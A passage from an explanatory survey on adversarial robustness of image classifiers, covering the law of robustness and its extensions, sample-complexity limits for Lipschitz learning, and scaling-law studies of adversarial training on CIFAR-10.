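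Bubeck and Sellke make a similar adjustment for ImageNet and arrive at 10 to 100 billion parameters, an estimate they call speculative. LipNeXt has two billion, 5 to 50 times fewer. For handwritten digits, they estimate 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. These results match the estimate only loosely, but much better than they match the old rule of one parameter per example.

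The law does not directly apply to test images. About nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit because a network can store every training example and place a gentle bump of the right height on each. That function outputs zero far from the training examples, so it does not generalise to new ones. The law also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping improves robustness in practice.

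The law concerns a function's steepest slope, not its average slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the noisy labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so this roughness, like narrow dips, would barely increase a Tikhonov penalty.

### Extensions of the law

Isoperimetry is a strong assumption. For example, images that all lie along a line behave as if they had one dimension, however many pixels they have. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop the assumption and obtain a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded set. They suggest that about n parameters may therefore be enough for some data, though a weaker lower bound does not prove that fewer parameters suffice.

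Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) for models of any size. As the number of examples n grows, some must lie closer together while their noisy labels still differ, so fitting them requires a steeper function. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004 if d is the full 3,072 dimensions and about 1.5 if d is 28, so this bound hardly constrains current networks. Their advice to shrink very large training sets for robustness also applies only to models that fit the noise.

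Another weakness of the original law is that it bounds the slope of a score, and rescaling the score changes the slope without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that if a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error possible for its model class, its class stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n. Up to an unknown constant, this bound is 1/√d when p is close to n, or about 0.02 for CIFAR-10 inputs scaled to length 1. As in the original law, such a classifier needs about nd parameters to keep the average distance from shrinking as d grows.

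This version covers classifiers that have no useful Lipschitz constant, such as networks with rounded weights. It still assumes isoperimetry and a nonzero lowest error, and the basic theorem covers only finite collections of classifiers. For networks with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues use the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant instead. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both stability measures and test accuracy rose with network width.

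More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to robustness on new data. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, R the mean squared training error without an attack, and L the Lipschitz constant. An attack with budget ε can raise the training error to at most (√R + Lε)², while the expected error on new data is at least σ². The gap between the two is therefore at least

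σ² − (√R + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. Without an attack, the same formula gives a lower bound of 0.21. The result shows that a smooth model that has fitted noise will do worse on new data, but it doesn't show that attacks widen the gap. More and colleagues find that the order n^(1/d) stays the same when they consider all Lipschitz functions together. When they consider only functions with a small loss, their bound also depends on the budget.

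### Why smoothness alone is not enough to learn from

A Lipschitz limit lets a learner draw conclusions only about inputs close to a training example. Suppose a prediction is reliable only if the input shares a box with sides of length 0.1 with a training example. A unit square contains 100 such boxes, a ten-dimensional unit cube contains 10 billion, and the 3,072-dimensional unit cube of all CIFAR-10 images contains 10³⁰⁷². Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of examples any learning method needs to find a function that has a bounded Lipschitz constant and predicts well grows exponentially with the input dimension.

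Béthune and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for 1-Lipschitz classifiers that abstain when their score is below a margin m. They bound the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that these classifiers can label in every possible way. Learning requires more examples as the VC dimension grows. For d-dimensional inputs in a ball of radius 1, the VC dimension is between (1/m)^d and (3/m)^d, whatever the size of the network. For m = 0.5 and d = 10, that is between about 1,000 and 60 million.

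Prach and Lampert show that this can happen even when ordinary learning is easy. In their task, every input number except the last is +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of these numbers. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny δ. A learner that uses the last number is always right, but an attacker can erase that number. A robust classifier must learn the label of each combination of signs separately. For 50,000 examples, their construction uses 23 dimensions, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of them, so the learner's robust accuracy is below 51% on average, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić use a similar shortcut, but the obstacle in their tasks is the size of the network.

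Photographs may be much easier to classify robustly, because their labels are not arbitrary functions. People recognise them robustly without seeing anything like 10³⁰⁷² examples. Photographs also occupy few dimensions, which Prach and Lampert put at 28 after measuring how quickly the nearest training image gets closer as the dataset grows. But with 28 dimensions, halving that distance would still take 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many images. They estimate that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest image would need about 10³¹ images to have neighbours at a distance close to 1. A robust learner must therefore use some structure beyond smoothness and low dimension.

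### What doubling the data achieves

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points. More computation on the same images helped much less. After long training, a convolutional network did no better than a fully connected one, so the built-in assumptions that help ordinary image classifiers seem to contribute little here.

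The size of the networks was not the limit either. One fully connected network with fewer than 80 million weights, about half of nd, certified almost all its training images even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. This does not contradict the law of robustness, since CIFAR-10 has few noisy labels and a low effective dimension, but it suggests that the law is not what limits current networks on this dataset.

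Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. To see which components matter, they trained ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks on selected ones.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on test images |
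|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Directions with only 2% of the variance are enough for 85% accuracy but are almost useless to a robust network, much like the weakly predictive numbers in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. However, these directions explain little of the accuracy lost to robustness. Removing them lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only 3 points, and the robust network still certifies just 61% of test images using the remaining directions. The robust network mostly has difficulty generalising from patterns that are large enough to be robust.

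Artificially generated images can provide more training data. If each doubling kept adding 5 points, a million images would raise certified accuracy to about 84%. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite reached 78.1% with a million generated images, and LipNeXt has since reached 81.7%. The gains shrink unless the network also grows, and generated images may be less useful than real ones.

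### Scaling up adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improves with scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss with the formula

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

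where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E depend on the quality of the images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. With good images, the best use of extra computation was to enlarge the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate.

Using these results, they trained a network on 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 3 points above the previous best. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as this training run, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. An extrapolation this long could easily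 be wrong, and a better architecture or training method would change the prediction.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked test images, not much higher than the predicted plateau. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture enough that its original label no longer fitted. For example, one perturbed image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the participants.

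This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that the classes are too far apart for such a small perturbation to cross from one to another, but they measured only the distance to other images in the dataset. A perturbed photograph of a horse can look like something else without being close to any actual photograph of that thing. A classifier could therefore score 100% on the benchmark, but only by keeping the label "horse" where people would disagree.

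Later work has barely changed the measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. The top network in *VanillaBench*'s July 2026 list adds MeanSparse to the same architecture and reaches 75.3%. The predicted plateau is still about 15 points higher, so nobody has yet been able to test the prediction directly.
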